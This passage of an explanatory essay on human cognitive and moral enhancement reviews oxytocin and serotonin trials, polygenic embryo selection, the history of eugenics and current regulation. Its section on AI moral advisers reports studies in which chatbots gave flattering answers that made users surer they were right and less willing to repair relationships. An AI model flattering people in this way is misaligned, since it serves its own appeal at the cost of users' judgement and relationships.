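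This argument works better for old weapons than for new ones. A terrorist needs no new science to drive a lorry into a crowd, but the first atomic bombs required some of the best physicists alive. Once someone has made a discovery, others can copy it with much less talent. A society of more intelligent people could therefore produce more cures and more inventions that less able people could misuse. The balance of benefit and harm would depend on which ideas it found first and how easily they spread.

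Benson-Tilsen advocates strong amplification, but in *HIA and X-risk part 2* ("HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification and "X-risk" for existential risk) he collects arguments against it. He doesn't believe all of them as he presents them, though some give him "real pause". One argument is that raising IQ would make people more capable but not necessarily wiser. If people already pursue dangerous technologies unwisely, making them better at it would increase the danger.

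He asks readers to imagine a three-year-old who suddenly gains the strength of an adult. The physical damage would be limited if the child also gained an adult's self-control, but without it the result would be disastrous. The danger comes from improving one ability without also improving the one that normally keeps it in check.

The comparison probably exaggerates the problem for any one person. Three-year-olds have much less self-control than adults, whereas enhanced adults would start with an adult's self-control. Gifted people are already far more intelligent than average without obviously needing far more self-control. But the comparison fits humanity as a whole better, because a society's restraint comes largely from laws, customs and experience, which can take decades to adapt to a new power.

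Benson-Tilsen argues that the first enhancements would probably target IQ rather than wisdom. People find it hard to increase what they can't measure, and IQ is fairly easy to measure while wisdom is not. Parents could then choose an embryo by its predicted IQ but would have no comparable prediction of its judgement.

Ordinary people might also be less able to keep highly enhanced people in check, because it would be harder to notice when one was lying or mistaken and harder to punish one who broke the rules. Enhanced people might become overconfident because they were used to being cleverer than everyone around them. If the first large group of them formed a close community, they might make the same errors and be slower to correct one another, and everyone else might trust them too much. The malign-minority calculation doesn't include this danger, since well-meaning people could also cause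 a catastrophe if they shared a mistaken belief and were confident in it.

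## Could moral improvement accompany cognitive enhancement?

Persson and Savulescu think moral enhancement is urgent but admit that no effective treatment exists yet. Researchers have tested a few candidates, mostly in laboratory games, and the results give some idea of how far moral improvement lags behind cognitive enhancement.

### What a treatment would have to improve

Someone who behaves badly may lack empathy, fairness, self-control, concern for strangers or good judgement, and a treatment for one of these might do nothing for the others. Persson and Savulescu would try to strengthen altruism and a sense of justice. They define empathy as the ability to imagine vividly what another person feels, and regard it as only part of altruism. A skilled torturer may have empathy in this sense, but an altruist also wants the other person to feel good.

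Improving one moral trait can make conduct worse. A health official might have to divide 1,000 vaccine doses between her home town and a distant town where the disease is spreading faster. A drug that strengthened her attachment to people she knows would make her a better friend and neighbour, but it would also tempt her to keep the doses in her home town, where they would save fewer lives.

Generous people seem prone to favour their own group. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, the odds that participants would make a generous choice were about 4.6 times higher when the other person belonged to their own group, and the gap was wider among participants who were more generous in general. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that making people more generous wouldn't necessarily make them more impartial. Persson and Savulescu want a stronger sense of justice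 to counteract favouritism, and they accept that this would weaken family ties to some extent.

In *Better Living Through Chemistry?* (2013), Sparrow objects that changing what people do, or even what they feel, doesn't make them more moral. Sedative gas can stop an assault without improving the attacker. Whisky may give someone the courage to do the right thing today and the wrong thing tomorrow. The drug ecstasy makes people feel compassion, but it could make them worse at following principles or at helping distant strangers. Many philosophers, especially followers of Kant, think that moral action requires acting for the right reasons. On that view, Sparrow says, a drug would have to make people "brave only in the service of a just cause".

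This standard may be higher than necessary for preventing catastrophes. If a drug removed a man's wish to poison a city, the city would be safer even if he deserved no credit. But Sparrow's examples also point to a safety risk, because a drug that changes feelings without improving judgement will sometimes lead people to do the wrong thing.

### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and social bonding. It became the best-known candidate for moral enhancement after Kosfeld and colleagues (2005) gave it to men as a nasal spray before they played a trust game similar to the one in the truck-driver study. In this version, the experimenter triples whatever the first player, the investor, transfers (*Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits*). In the 2005 study, 13 of the 29 investors on oxytocin transferred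 everything they had, compared with 6 of 29 on a placebo.

The players who received the money could repay trust or abuse it, and they returned no more on oxytocin than on the placebo. Even the original result was therefore poor evidence of better morals, since trusting strangers more can make a person easier to cheat.

Other researchers struggled to repeat the finding. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* cites a 2015 review that counted six failed replications. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, also failed twice to repeat a large effect in a different test, which measured whether people sealed an envelope containing confidential information about themselves. A team that included the senior researcher from the 2005 study then ran a much larger replication with 677 men in Germany and Belgium (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, *What makes us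 trust another person?*). They found no general effect on trust, though oxytocin seemed to increase trust among distrustful men who had no contact with the other players before the game.

They noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it could easily have been chance. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025) therefore made it the hypothesis of a new experiment with 359 distrustful men, reported in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*. According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* (2026), the men on oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money to a stranger than those on a placebo. Adding 219 distrustful men from an earlier study raised the estimate to almost 17%. The 15% estimate is fairer because the earlier data had helped suggest the hypothesis.

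Kroll and colleagues tested 211 people, pooled the results with data from 321 participants in the large replication, and found no meaningful effect on trust. Both results could be right if oxytocin affects only distrustful men, but such a narrow effect would do little for public safety.

### Oxytocin and group loyalty

Carsten De Dreu and his colleagues tested whether oxytocin makes people kinder to everyone or only to their own group. *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology of parochial altruism* describes three of their experiments, in which oxytocin increased trust and generosity towards a person's own group but did not increase hostility to others. *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members* (De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues, 2012) reports a later experiment, in which men given oxytocin were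 more inclined to withhold cooperation from a rival group when this protected vulnerable members of their own.

*Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, a review, reports that Dutch participants on oxytocin liked other Dutch people more, while their feelings about foreigners didn't change. That would be enough to mislead the health official, who could send too few doses to the distant town without feeling any hostility toward it.

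The evidence on oxytocin is mixed. In *The effects of intranasal oxytocin on black participants’ responses to outgroup acceptance and rejection*, oxytocin increased liking and cooperation towards members of another group who had given friendly feedback. Cherki, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism*, describe the findings on rival groups as inconsistent, since several studies found more aggression and others less. The effect may also depend on a person's history. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men’s generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, reports that in one study oxytocin increased donations among people who had experienced more adversity as children. Giving everyone the same oxytocin spray could therefore make some people less generous.

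### Serotonin and harm

The antidepressant citalopram increases the activity of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram and asked them about dilemmas such as whether to kill one person to save five. The drug made people more likely to say that causing harm was wrong, but only when the harm was vivid and personal. It also made them less likely to reject unfair offers of money. Rejecting such an offer costs the other player money, so the same reluctance to do harm made people less willing to punish unfairness.

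In a later experiment, Crockett and colleagues (2015) used real electric shocks. Volunteers on a placebo gave up about 44 pence for each shock they spared a stranger, while volunteers on citalopram gave up about 73 pence. But citalopram also increased the amount volunteers gave up to spare themselves a shock, from about 35 to 60 pence. The drug seems to have made people more averse to pain in general, which benefited strangers too.

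In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, which used a similar task, 46 people chose the more painful option more often on oxytocin than on a placebo. Yet when they stood to lose money, oxytocin restored their tendency to spare others more than themselves. Whether this counts as moral improvement depends on whether the aim is to reduce total harm or to make people less selfish about who suffers it.

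These experiments mostly used single doses and small stakes. Millions of people take drugs like citalopram every day for depression, and doctors would probably have noticed by now if the drugs made patients much kinder.

### Selecting embryos for kindness

Persson and Savulescu argue that altruism and fairness have a biological basis, partly because identical twins resemble each other in their sense of justice. Wallace and colleagues (2007) studied Swedish twins and estimated that genetic differences explain more than 40% of the variation in how people respond to unfair offers. Cesarini and colleagues (2008) estimated that genetic differences explain only about 10 to 20% of the variation in how people play trust games.

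The particular variants needed for a polygenic score are hard to find. Warrier and colleagues (2018) compared the DNA of 46,861 people with their answers to a questionnaire about empathy. Common variants together explained about 11% of the differences, but no single variant passed the usual statistical test. If a company could nevertheless build a score that captured all of that 11%, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise empathy by about 0.36 standard deviations, by the same calculation as for intelligence. That is equivalent to 5 or 6 points on an IQ-style scale. A score that captured only 1% would add about a tenth of a standard deviation, too little for a parent to notice.

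Selection would also affect other traits. In the same study, variants linked to higher empathy tended to go with a greater risk of schizophrenia (a genetic correlation of 0.19) and anorexia (0.32). Tielbeek and colleagues (2022) studied antisocial behaviour in 85,359 people and found that variants linked to it tended to go with lower intelligence (−0.40), so selecting for intelligence might reduce antisocial behaviour slightly. This fits the Swedish findings on violent crime, though less able offenders may again be easier to catch.

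Persson and Savulescu also suggest making men's levels of empathy and aggression more like women's. Women scored 0.65 standard deviations higher than men on Warrier and colleagues' questionnaire, but these were self-reports, which may partly reflect how people think a man or a woman should be. The scores don't show how much of the difference between men and women is biological, or that anyone could safely change it.

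### Moral education and AI advisers

The best evidence that conduct can be improved comes from teaching. Heller and colleagues (2017) reported randomised trials of a Chicago programme that taught teenage boys from poor neighbourhoods to stop and question their first reaction. In one exercise, a boy has 30 seconds to get a ball out of another boy's fist. Almost everyone uses force, and the instructor then points out that nobody asked for the ball. Arrests for violent crime fell by 45 to 50% during the programme, but the benefit faded after it ended. Nothing suggests that the boys had lacked decent motives before they learned to question their reactions.

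Arguments can also change behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel, who found that ethicists behave much like other professors, later ran an experiment with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer. They assigned 1,143 students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. In the meat group, the share of larger campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while in the charity group it stayed at 52%. Jalil and colleagues (2023) found that students who attended a talk about how meat affects the climate and health ate less meat for at least three years. These changes are modest, but they were measured in what people bought, and no drug for moral enhancement has a comparable record outside the laboratory.

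An AI adviser could in principle offer similar discussions to anyone with a phone. People like the advice. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated a chatbot's moral advice slightly more trustworthy than that of a newspaper's professional ethics columnist. But people can approve of advice that does them no good, so studies of what happens to their judgement and conduct are more useful:

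- Krügel and colleagues (2025) gave people advice on a moral dilemma and found that they followed it about as readily when it came without reasons. Advice changed their answers, but apparently not by improving their reasoning.
- Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. Those who received flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering chatbot more highly and were keener to use it again.
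- In an earlier test of honesty, Leib and colleagues (2024) let people earn more by lying about a die roll. AI-written advice that encouraged lying increased it, while AI-written advice that encouraged honesty had no effect. Advice written by people had the same results.

A company that wants customers to come back has a reason to sell them a flattering adviser. Some philosophers propose a "Socratic" adviser that would ask people questions instead of giving them answers, which might avoid both flattery and blind obedience. Even so, a popular adviser could lead many people to make the same mistakes. Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that language models were more biased than people towards doing nothing in moral dilemmas, and that some changed their advice when the researchers merely reworded the question.

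### Enhancing the researchers first

Gordon and Ragonese propose using cognitive enhancement to speed up the search for moral enhancement. They want a plan that takes the danger of mass destruction seriously, recognises the cost of delaying cognitive progress, and doesn't needlessly delay moral enhancement itself. It has four steps:

1. Regulators allow new cognitive enhancements only for researchers who are working on moral enhancement, and psychologists screen those researchers first.
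2. The researchers use their better memory, concentration and mental flexibility to look for a treatment, which might be a drug, a brain implant or an AI adviser.
3. If they find one that is safe and effective, governments offer it to everyone and encourage people to take it, but don't force them.
4. Members of the public may then have cognitive enhancement, provided that they have already accepted moral enhancement.

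The last step would require someone who wants a better memory to advance their career to accept a stronger conscience as well, which gives people a self-interested reason to become less selfish.

Gordon and Ragonese answer four objections. One is that some of the researchers might be wicked, and they would receive cognitive enhancement before any moral enhancement existed. Gordon and Ragonese reply that people who want to destroy humanity are very unlikely to be among a small, screened group. If one person in 10,000 would use greater intelligence to attempt mass murder, a group of 1,000 researchers would have about a 10% chance of including at least one such person, or about 1% if screening caught nine in ten. By comparison, 100 million enhanced members of the public would include about 10,000 such people. The group's small size therefore reduces the danger more than screening does.

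But scientists who work on dangerous subjects may not be typical. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines for the US Army, posted the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before he could be tried, and some scientists doubt that the evidence was conclusive. If the FBI was right, working on a protective technology did not guarantee good character.

Another objection is that cognitive enhancements developed for researchers might leak to the public. Gordon and Ragonese accept that this could happen but think the danger of having no moral enhancement is greater. They give no estimate of either risk. A leak would be especially hard to reverse if the enhancement were a drug that other laboratories could copy.

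Critics might also say that teams make scientific discoveries, so enhancing individuals would achieve little. Gordon and Ragonese reply that teams divide work according to each member's expertise, and that better memory and concentration also help people check one another's work. This is convincing, but the slow part of the research may be following patients for years to find out whether they behave better.

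The final objection Gordon and Ragonese consider is that enhancement could create inequality, since cognitively enhanced researchers might gain power over other people and morally enhanced citizens might claim a right to rule. They reply that few people would have cognitive enhancement at first and that moral enhancement would be voluntary. They admit that some inequality would remain, but consider it less serious than the threat to humanity's survival. However, limiting enhancement to a few people would create a small group with unusual abilities, which is what critics of inequality fear.

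Another difficulty with the plan is deciding when the treatment works. If one person in a million wants to cause mass death, a trial with 10,000 volunteers has only a 1% chance of including one. Researchers could show that a treatment made ordinary people more generous, but they could hardly show that it reformed the people it was meant to stop. If they never found an effective treatment, the public would never get cognitive enhancement, and the harm from delay would keep growing.

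Gordon and Ragonese's plan also suits only treatments for adults. Parents who select an embryo for intelligence can't obtain its consent to moral enhancement, and a child selected today would take more than two decades to become a researcher. Yet genetic methods offer the largest gains in intelligence that anyone has seriously proposed, while the drugs available to adults offer very little. The plan would therefore become useful only if someone invented a much better way to enhance adults.

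### Imperfect designers and unwilling patients

In *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*, Andersson presents a dilemma about where to start a moral enhancement programme. If people design the programme before anyone has been enhanced, their moral faults will affect the design. If they enhance people first, unenhanced people will have to run the institution that supervises the treatment. Sparrow calls this a "bootstrapping" problem and adds that a government could use the same technology to make its citizens docile, which is probably easier than making them good.

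In the comments on Andersson's post, Owen Schaefer replies that moral education faces the same problem, because flawed adults teach children. People may usually judge well but occasionally fail, with terrible results. If so, they could use their usual good judgement to design a remedy for those failures. Andersson agrees that his argument also applies to education, but thinks biological enhancement is riskier. He has a point, since pupils can argue with a bad lesson or ignore it.

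Designers would also have to choose between values. One commenter points out that Indians tend to see climate change as a colonial injustice, while Americans tend to see it as a pollution problem. Greater moral concern might only make each side more certain. Sparrow argues that the designers of any real programme would have to decide how much altruism matters compared with justice, and that a state would then impose one contested answer on everyone.

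Even a well-designed treatment would miss many of the people who need it most, because a person who enjoys hurting others has little reason to want a cure. Another commenter suggests that employers could spread moral enhancement without compulsion. Banks, hospitals and police forces would prefer enhanced applicants, so ambitious people would accept treatment even if they thought they were already good enough. But as someone pointed out in reply, employers might want loyalty more than kindness. And someone planning an attack alone might not care about getting such a job.

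Other people know they are weak-willed and would like help. A man who regrets losing his temper might take a drug for it, as a smoker uses nicotine patches. Sparrow accepts that such treatment can increase a person's autonomy. It could prevent a good deal of ordinary harm but would do little about malicious people.

### Compulsion and power over others

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu argued that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who need it most are the least likely to want it. The philosopher Parker Crutchfield (2019) argues that a compulsory programme should also be secret. Gordon and Ragonese reject compulsion because it would violate people's control over their own bodies.

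John Harris fears that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu reply that it wouldn't, whichever theory of free will is true. If people can be free even though earlier causes determine their choices, enhanced people can be free too, because enhancement only changes which causes lead them to do what they think is right. If people are free because nothing fully determines their choices, enhancement couldn't fully determine them either. An enhanced person would be as free as a naturally honest one, who could steal but would never want to.

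They also doubt that better thinking can replace biological treatment in every case. Their example is hormonal treatment for men who are sexually attracted to children. The treatment reduces the risk of offences by lowering the sex drive, and they argue that no improvement in reasoning would work as well.

Sparrow thinks Savulescu and Persson's argument about free will ignores the threat that other people pose to freedom. He borrows the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could stop him at any time. Sparrow applies this to their imaginary "God machine", which changes people's minds only when they are about to choose something seriously immoral. A well-behaved person would never notice it. But the machine could change any other intention in the same way, so everyone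 would live under its power.

For the same reason, he thinks moral education differs from a drug even if they have the same effects on the brain. A teacher addresses pupils as people who could ask for reasons and answer back, whereas a drug works whether or not the patient is persuaded. He accepts that real education sometimes relies on mere conditioning.

Defenders can answer that police and courts also have power over everyone, and that laws keep this power from becoming tyranny. On Pettit's own account, power doesn't dominate people if they effectively control how others use it. Sparrow agrees that strong democratic institutions would make the technology safer. But he argues that a country with such institutions and a well-educated public probably wouldn't need moral enhancement, because it could deal with war, terrorism and climate change through politics. He worries more about countries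 without them, where rulers could use a bogus science of morality to claim to be better than the people they ruled.

He is too optimistic about good institutions. Norway was one of the world's strongest democracies in 2011, when Anders Breivik murdered 77 people there. But a voluntary moral improvement programme would probably not have reached him, and a compulsory one would have had to treat about five million Norwegians to change him.

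## Who would gain from enhancement, and who would decide?

A government that could make its citizens kinder, or choose which of them became more intelligent, would have a great deal of power over them. In the United States, where parents can already buy embryo selection for intelligence, companies and their customers make that choice. Whether other people gain depends on what the children do with the extra ability and on how many others have it.

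### Posts and discoveries

Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded the screening company Genomic Prediction, expects people to want a tool that would give their child a "three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT", according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. But MIT admits only about 1,300 undergraduates a year, and it would still admit about that many if every family used the tool. Intelligence is a positional good when people use it to win such places, but not when they use it to develop a vaccine.

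Enhancement can benefit society even when it doesn't improve anyone's chances of getting a job. Suppose that 1,000 people with an average IQ of 100 apply for 100 research posts, and that employers choose purely by ability. If every applicant gains ten points, the ranking stays the same and the same 100 people get the posts. But their average IQ rises from about 126 to 136. If they would have made 50 useful discoveries without enhancement, and each extra point adds 2% to that number (both figures are invented), they would make 60 with it. The 900 rejected applicants would benefit from the extra ten discoveries too, provided that laboratories have the money and equipment to pursue more ideas.

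Now suppose only the richest 200 applicants buy the treatment and gain ten points. On a normal curve, they would win about 43 posts instead of 20, and everyone else would win 57 instead of 80. The average IQ of the successful applicants would rise by only about 3 points, giving 53 discoveries. The buyers would do better than if everyone had the treatment, but the public would get three extra discoveries instead of ten.

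The advantage of swimming faster is almost purely positional. According to The Hastings Center's *Enhancing Humans*, 23 of the 25 swimmers who broke world records at the 2008 Olympics wore a body suit that reduced drag. The sport's governing body later banned the suit. The public lost very little from the ban, since faster swimmers don't create more medals, but a ban on something that helped biologists find cures could lead to preventable deaths.

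### Private purchase, public provision or selected access

In the United States, people who want embryo selection currently buy it privately. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts a full cycle of embryo sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000, and describes the customers as mainly technology executives, investors and entrepreneurs. Some prices will probably fall. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. But embryo selection also requires IVF, whose price has not fallen nearly as fast.

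Genetic advantages can also accumulate in a way that the advantages of private tuition can't. If rich families gained 5 IQ points by selection in each generation and their children married one another, their descendants would be about 15 points ahead after three generations.

Governments could instead offer the treatment to everyone. Israel already pays for IVF until a woman has two children, and *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* contrasts its "techno-enthusiasm" with Germany's legal caution. But about 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, so even at $50,000 each, universal embryo selection would cost $180 billion a year, for a gain of perhaps 3 IQ points per child. A year of American schooling costs about $17,000 per pupil and adds 1 to 5 points, although these may not be gains in g.

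Equal access also wouldn't guarantee equal benefit. Some couples object to IVF, and the scores are less accurate for people without European ancestry. A government that paid for selection would have to decide which traits to cover, and this would give officials influence over the makeup of the next generation.

A government might instead restrict enhancement to people it trusted, as Gordon and Ragonese propose doing at first with researchers. But officials can't assess an embryo's character, so they would have to choose among parents and hope that the children turned out like them.

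| Who gets enhancement | Inequality | Concentration of power | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who can pay | Widens, especially while prices are high | Families with money and influence gain ability as well | Few enhanced people at first, but nobody checks their intentions |
| Everyone, at public expense | Could narrow, if people use it and benefit equally | Ability is widespread, but the state influences which traits count | More malicious people become capable, and so do more of the people who could stop them |
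| Selected people | A small group is ahead of everyone else | Greatest, both for the group and for whoever selects it | Fewest dangerous people, but ordinary people would find them harder to stop |

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen assumes general access when he assesses the dangers of enhancement. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he gives several reasons:

- Keeping an effective method from most people would be largely infeasible, and morally fraught. He doesn't think inventors must share a method immediately in every case, but he sees a strong moral reason to do so.
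- Restricting access would justifiably cause conflict, even if the restriction were morally right. He regards it as something that a member of society in good standing shouldn't do.
- Parents already use embryo screening to reduce their children's risk of disease. Society therefore has a strong interest in equal access to the technology, at least once the expensive early stages of development are over.
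- General access is the harder case to defend. An argument that enhancement reduces danger even when anyone can have it doesn't depend on choosing the right people.

The first two reasons are persuasive for a cheap drug that any competent laboratory could copy, but weaker for a procedure that needs a specialist clinic, because its price can keep most people out without anyone deciding to exclude them. Equal access would then require a public subsidy. Benson-Tilsen's argument supports such a subsidy but doesn't ensure that there would be one.

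### Competition between countries and generations

Countries might enhance their citizens for fear of falling behind. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a regime might speed up its work on AI if a rival were pursuing enhancement without sharing it. Military strength matters largely in comparison with a rival's, so if two hostile countries each doubled their supply of able weapons scientists, neither would be safer. Medical research can benefit both countries, since a cure discovered in one can save lives in the other.

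An arms race in embryo selection would at least be slow. A child from an embryo selected in 2027 would start work as a scientist in about 2050, long after most of today's leaders had left office. But an agreement to limit such a race would be hard to enforce, because a clinic that selected for intelligence would look like any other IVF clinic.

Robert Sparrow's "enhanced rat race" could also happen within a country. In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), he compares genetic enhancements to phones, which soon go out of date. A child born in 2040 with a gain of 10 points might start a career in 2062 and compete ten years later with new graduates who had gained 30. Workers already compete with younger people with newer training, but they can retrain, whereas they could not redo a genetic enhancement made before birth.

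The Flynn effect partly answers Sparrow's argument, since older people mostly kept their jobs and standing as younger generations outscored them. They also benefited from what younger people invented, as they would if enhancement increased discovery. But scores rose slowly, and Sparrow's argument depends on rapid, continuing improvement. A single round of embryo selection can't provide that, so the argument is a more serious objection to repeated selection or large-scale editing.

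### Choosing for a future child

In 2001 Julian Savulescu argued that parents who can choose among possible children should select the one they expect to have the best life, a principle he calls *procreative beneficence*. By "should" he means that parents have a good moral reason to do so, which other reasons can outweigh, and he opposes forcing them. He applied the principle to intelligence as well as disease, and thought the law should allow such selection even if it increased inequality.

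The principle favours selecting for intelligence only if intelligence makes life go better. Torbjörn Tännsjö denies that it does, while Savulescu regards it as useful for almost any plan a person might have. But part of that usefulness comes from being more intelligent than other people, and would disappear if every couple followed the principle. Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder (2013) proposed adding a principle of *procreative altruism*, which gives parents a reason to select a child who will do more for other people. Their proposal is closer to an argument from the common good, but it makes it easier to regard the child as a means to other people's ends.

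Michael Sandel objects to the attitude behind such choices. In a passage quoted by Jefferson and colleagues, he says that enhancement is a triumph of "willfulness over giftedness, of dominion over reverence". He thinks parents should be open to children they didn't design, and that trying to master the mystery of birth damages their love. He accepts medical treatment, which he sees as restoring a child's health. He also criticises parents who push their children through constant coaching, so pointing out that ambitious parents already exist doesn't answer his objection.

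A couple could choose an embryo simply to help their child, and love the child whatever happened. Sandel's objection also has little force against measures such as iodised salt, which raise intelligence without anyone designing a particular child. It is more convincing when parents spend $50,000 and expect a result, because the outcome for any one child is so uncertain. Ishii warns that parents may form such false expectations and come to treat children as objects.

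Disability advocates have a different concern. The bioethicist Adrienne Asch argued that when parents reject an embryo or fetus because of a disability, they let one trait stand for the whole person, and that this hurts people living with the same trait. A common reply is that preventing a disability needn't insult anyone, since women take folic acid to prevent spina bifida without implying that people who have it matter less. But folic acid helps a child who would have existed anyway, while selection replaces one possible child with another.

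*Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), from the ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, adds the practical concern that if fewer people have a condition, doctors may gain less experience of it and research may receive less money. Selection for IQ by polygenic score would have little such effect on severe intellectual disability, which usually results from a single mutation, an extra chromosome or an injury. But selection could still strengthen the belief that people with low scores are worth less.

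An embryo can't consent, but neither can a baby who is vaccinated. If parents who had a child by selecting an embryo had chosen differently, that child would not have existed, so it is hard to say the choice harmed the child unless the child's life is very bad. Editing can harm a child, because the same embryo might have developed safely without it. Editing mistakes could also pass to descendants, who had no say either.

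The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that children have a right to an open future, meaning that parents shouldn't close off choices the child should be free to make as an adult. Intelligence seems more likely to widen those choices than to narrow them. ASRM's committee fears that parents will narrow them anyway, for example by using an embryo's score to decide which activities to encourage or restrict. Such parents might discourage a child with a high predicted IQ from becoming a carpenter, even if she wanted to be one.

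Parents may also lose some of their own freedom. The Hastings Center thinks the main danger in most societies is competition rather than compulsion, because people could have little choice once those around them had enhanced themselves or their children. Banning enhancement would remove that pressure, but it would also prevent people from choosing enhancement and lose whatever discoveries enhanced people would have made.

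### Coercive eugenics

Twentieth-century governments tried to raise the intelligence of their populations by force. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. More than 30 American states eventually had such laws, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people under them. In 1927 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had classed as feeble-minded. Her foster parents had sent her to an institution after she became pregnant. She said their nephew had raped her. Officials also judged her baby daughter below average, but the girl later made her school's honour roll.

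Under a 1933 law, special courts in Nazi Germany ordered the sterilisation of about 400,000 people. The most common diagnosis was congenital feeble-mindedness, which examiners tested for partly by asking general knowledge questions. From 1939 the regime also murdered disabled people, more than 200,000 by historians' estimates. Democracies also sterilised people, and some continued for decades after the war. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, many of them under pressure. Japan sterilised about 25,000 under a law that lasted until 1996, most of them without consent.

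Embryo selection today differs from past eugenics programs in how it treats living people. Parents choose among their own embryos and can legally refuse, and no one is sterilized. These differences matter a great deal because the worst wrongs of eugenics were violence and killing.

People can be under strong pressure even when the law leaves them free to choose. In 1984 Singapore's government gave the children of graduate mothers priority in school admissions, because it worried that educated women were having too few children. It also offered poor women with little schooling a grant of S$10,000 if they were sterilised after one or two children. Nobody had to accept, but the sum was hard for a poor family to ignore. The school scheme was unpopular, and the government dropped it the next year. A modern insurer or government could apply similar pressure by charging parents more if they refused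 screening.

The old movement also claimed far more than its science could support, and today's marketing does the same to a lesser degree. Some of the social connections are uncomfortable too. The Berkeley Genomics Project, which Benson-Tilsen co-founded, held a meeting in 2025 for about 100 people interested in reproductive technology. Several participants told Undark, for its article *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*, that a blogger known for promoting race science was there. His presence is a reason to insist that parents decide which embryo to implant, rather than a movement with a theory about which groups are superior. It doesn't make the technology racist or the other participants responsible for his views.

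### Embryo selection in late 2026

American law lets companies sell predictions of embryos' intelligence. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) covers one such company, Herasight, and CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that another, Nucleus Genomics, offers predictions of intelligence and about 2,000 hereditary diseases. The Guardian reported in 2025 that Herasight charged $50,000 to assess any number of a couple's embryos, not including IVF.

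In September 2026 Nucleus announced a model that it said could "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the 14 points are the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have implanted an average embryo would gain half as much, about 7 points. A week earlier, the American advertising industry's watchdog had recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately identify which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

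Professional bodies oppose the practice. ASRM (2025) concluded that clinics should not offer polygenic screening, even for disease, and that it should be used only in supervised research. It regards selection for intelligence as outside reproductive medicine. One reason it opposes screening is that companies can make small benefits sound large. Screening might reduce a child's risk of type 1 diabetes by 35%, but because the disease is rare, that is only 0.12 percentage points. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics also says that clinics should not offer such testing yet, in a statement quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *ACMG*. Both positions are recommendations that companies can ignore.

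*The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that screening stigmatises disability and undermines unconditional love. It calls on Congress to legislate.

Several European countries are much stricter. Germany and Italy limit embryo testing to preventing serious genetic disease, while France and the United Kingdom don't allow selection by polygenic score, according to Pourquoi Docteur's *FIV : le test génétique des embryons, un risque de dérives éthiques ?*. The British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), bases its position on a 1990 law that lists the permitted purposes of embryo testing. In *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*, its chief executive, Thompson, says a clinic would break the law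 by using polygenic results to select an embryo, even if a company abroad had done the analysis. He also warns that parents might discard healthy embryos and so reduce their chances of having a baby.

British couples get around the ban by asking the laboratory for their embryos' genetic data, sending it to an American company, and then telling the clinic which embryo they prefer. BioNews' *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P* points out that a clinic can't easily enforce the ban if patients don't explain their preference. Thompson denies that patients have an automatic right to the data, but BioNews' *PGT-P in the UK* argues that data protection law generally gives them one. BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK* argues for legalisation on safety grounds, because couples can obtain the scores but British clinicians can't help them understand what the scores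 mean when they choose an embryo.

That is a good argument for letting doctors discuss the scores honestly. It doesn't show that selection for intelligence should be legal, but a ban does little to protect patients if it mostly stops them from getting advice.

Regulators have options between a ban and an open market. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* (Munday and Savulescu, 2021) contrasts rules that allow selection only against disease with the American approach. It proposes a third model that would judge each trait by its effect on the child's well-being. This model could allow selection for intelligence if intelligence improves lives, so officials would have to settle the dispute between Savulescu and Tännsjö over whether it does. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* (Haining, Savulescu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the decisions a country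 would need to make if it permitted screening, including who would be eligible and what parents would have to learn first.

### Gene editing and the calls for a moratorium

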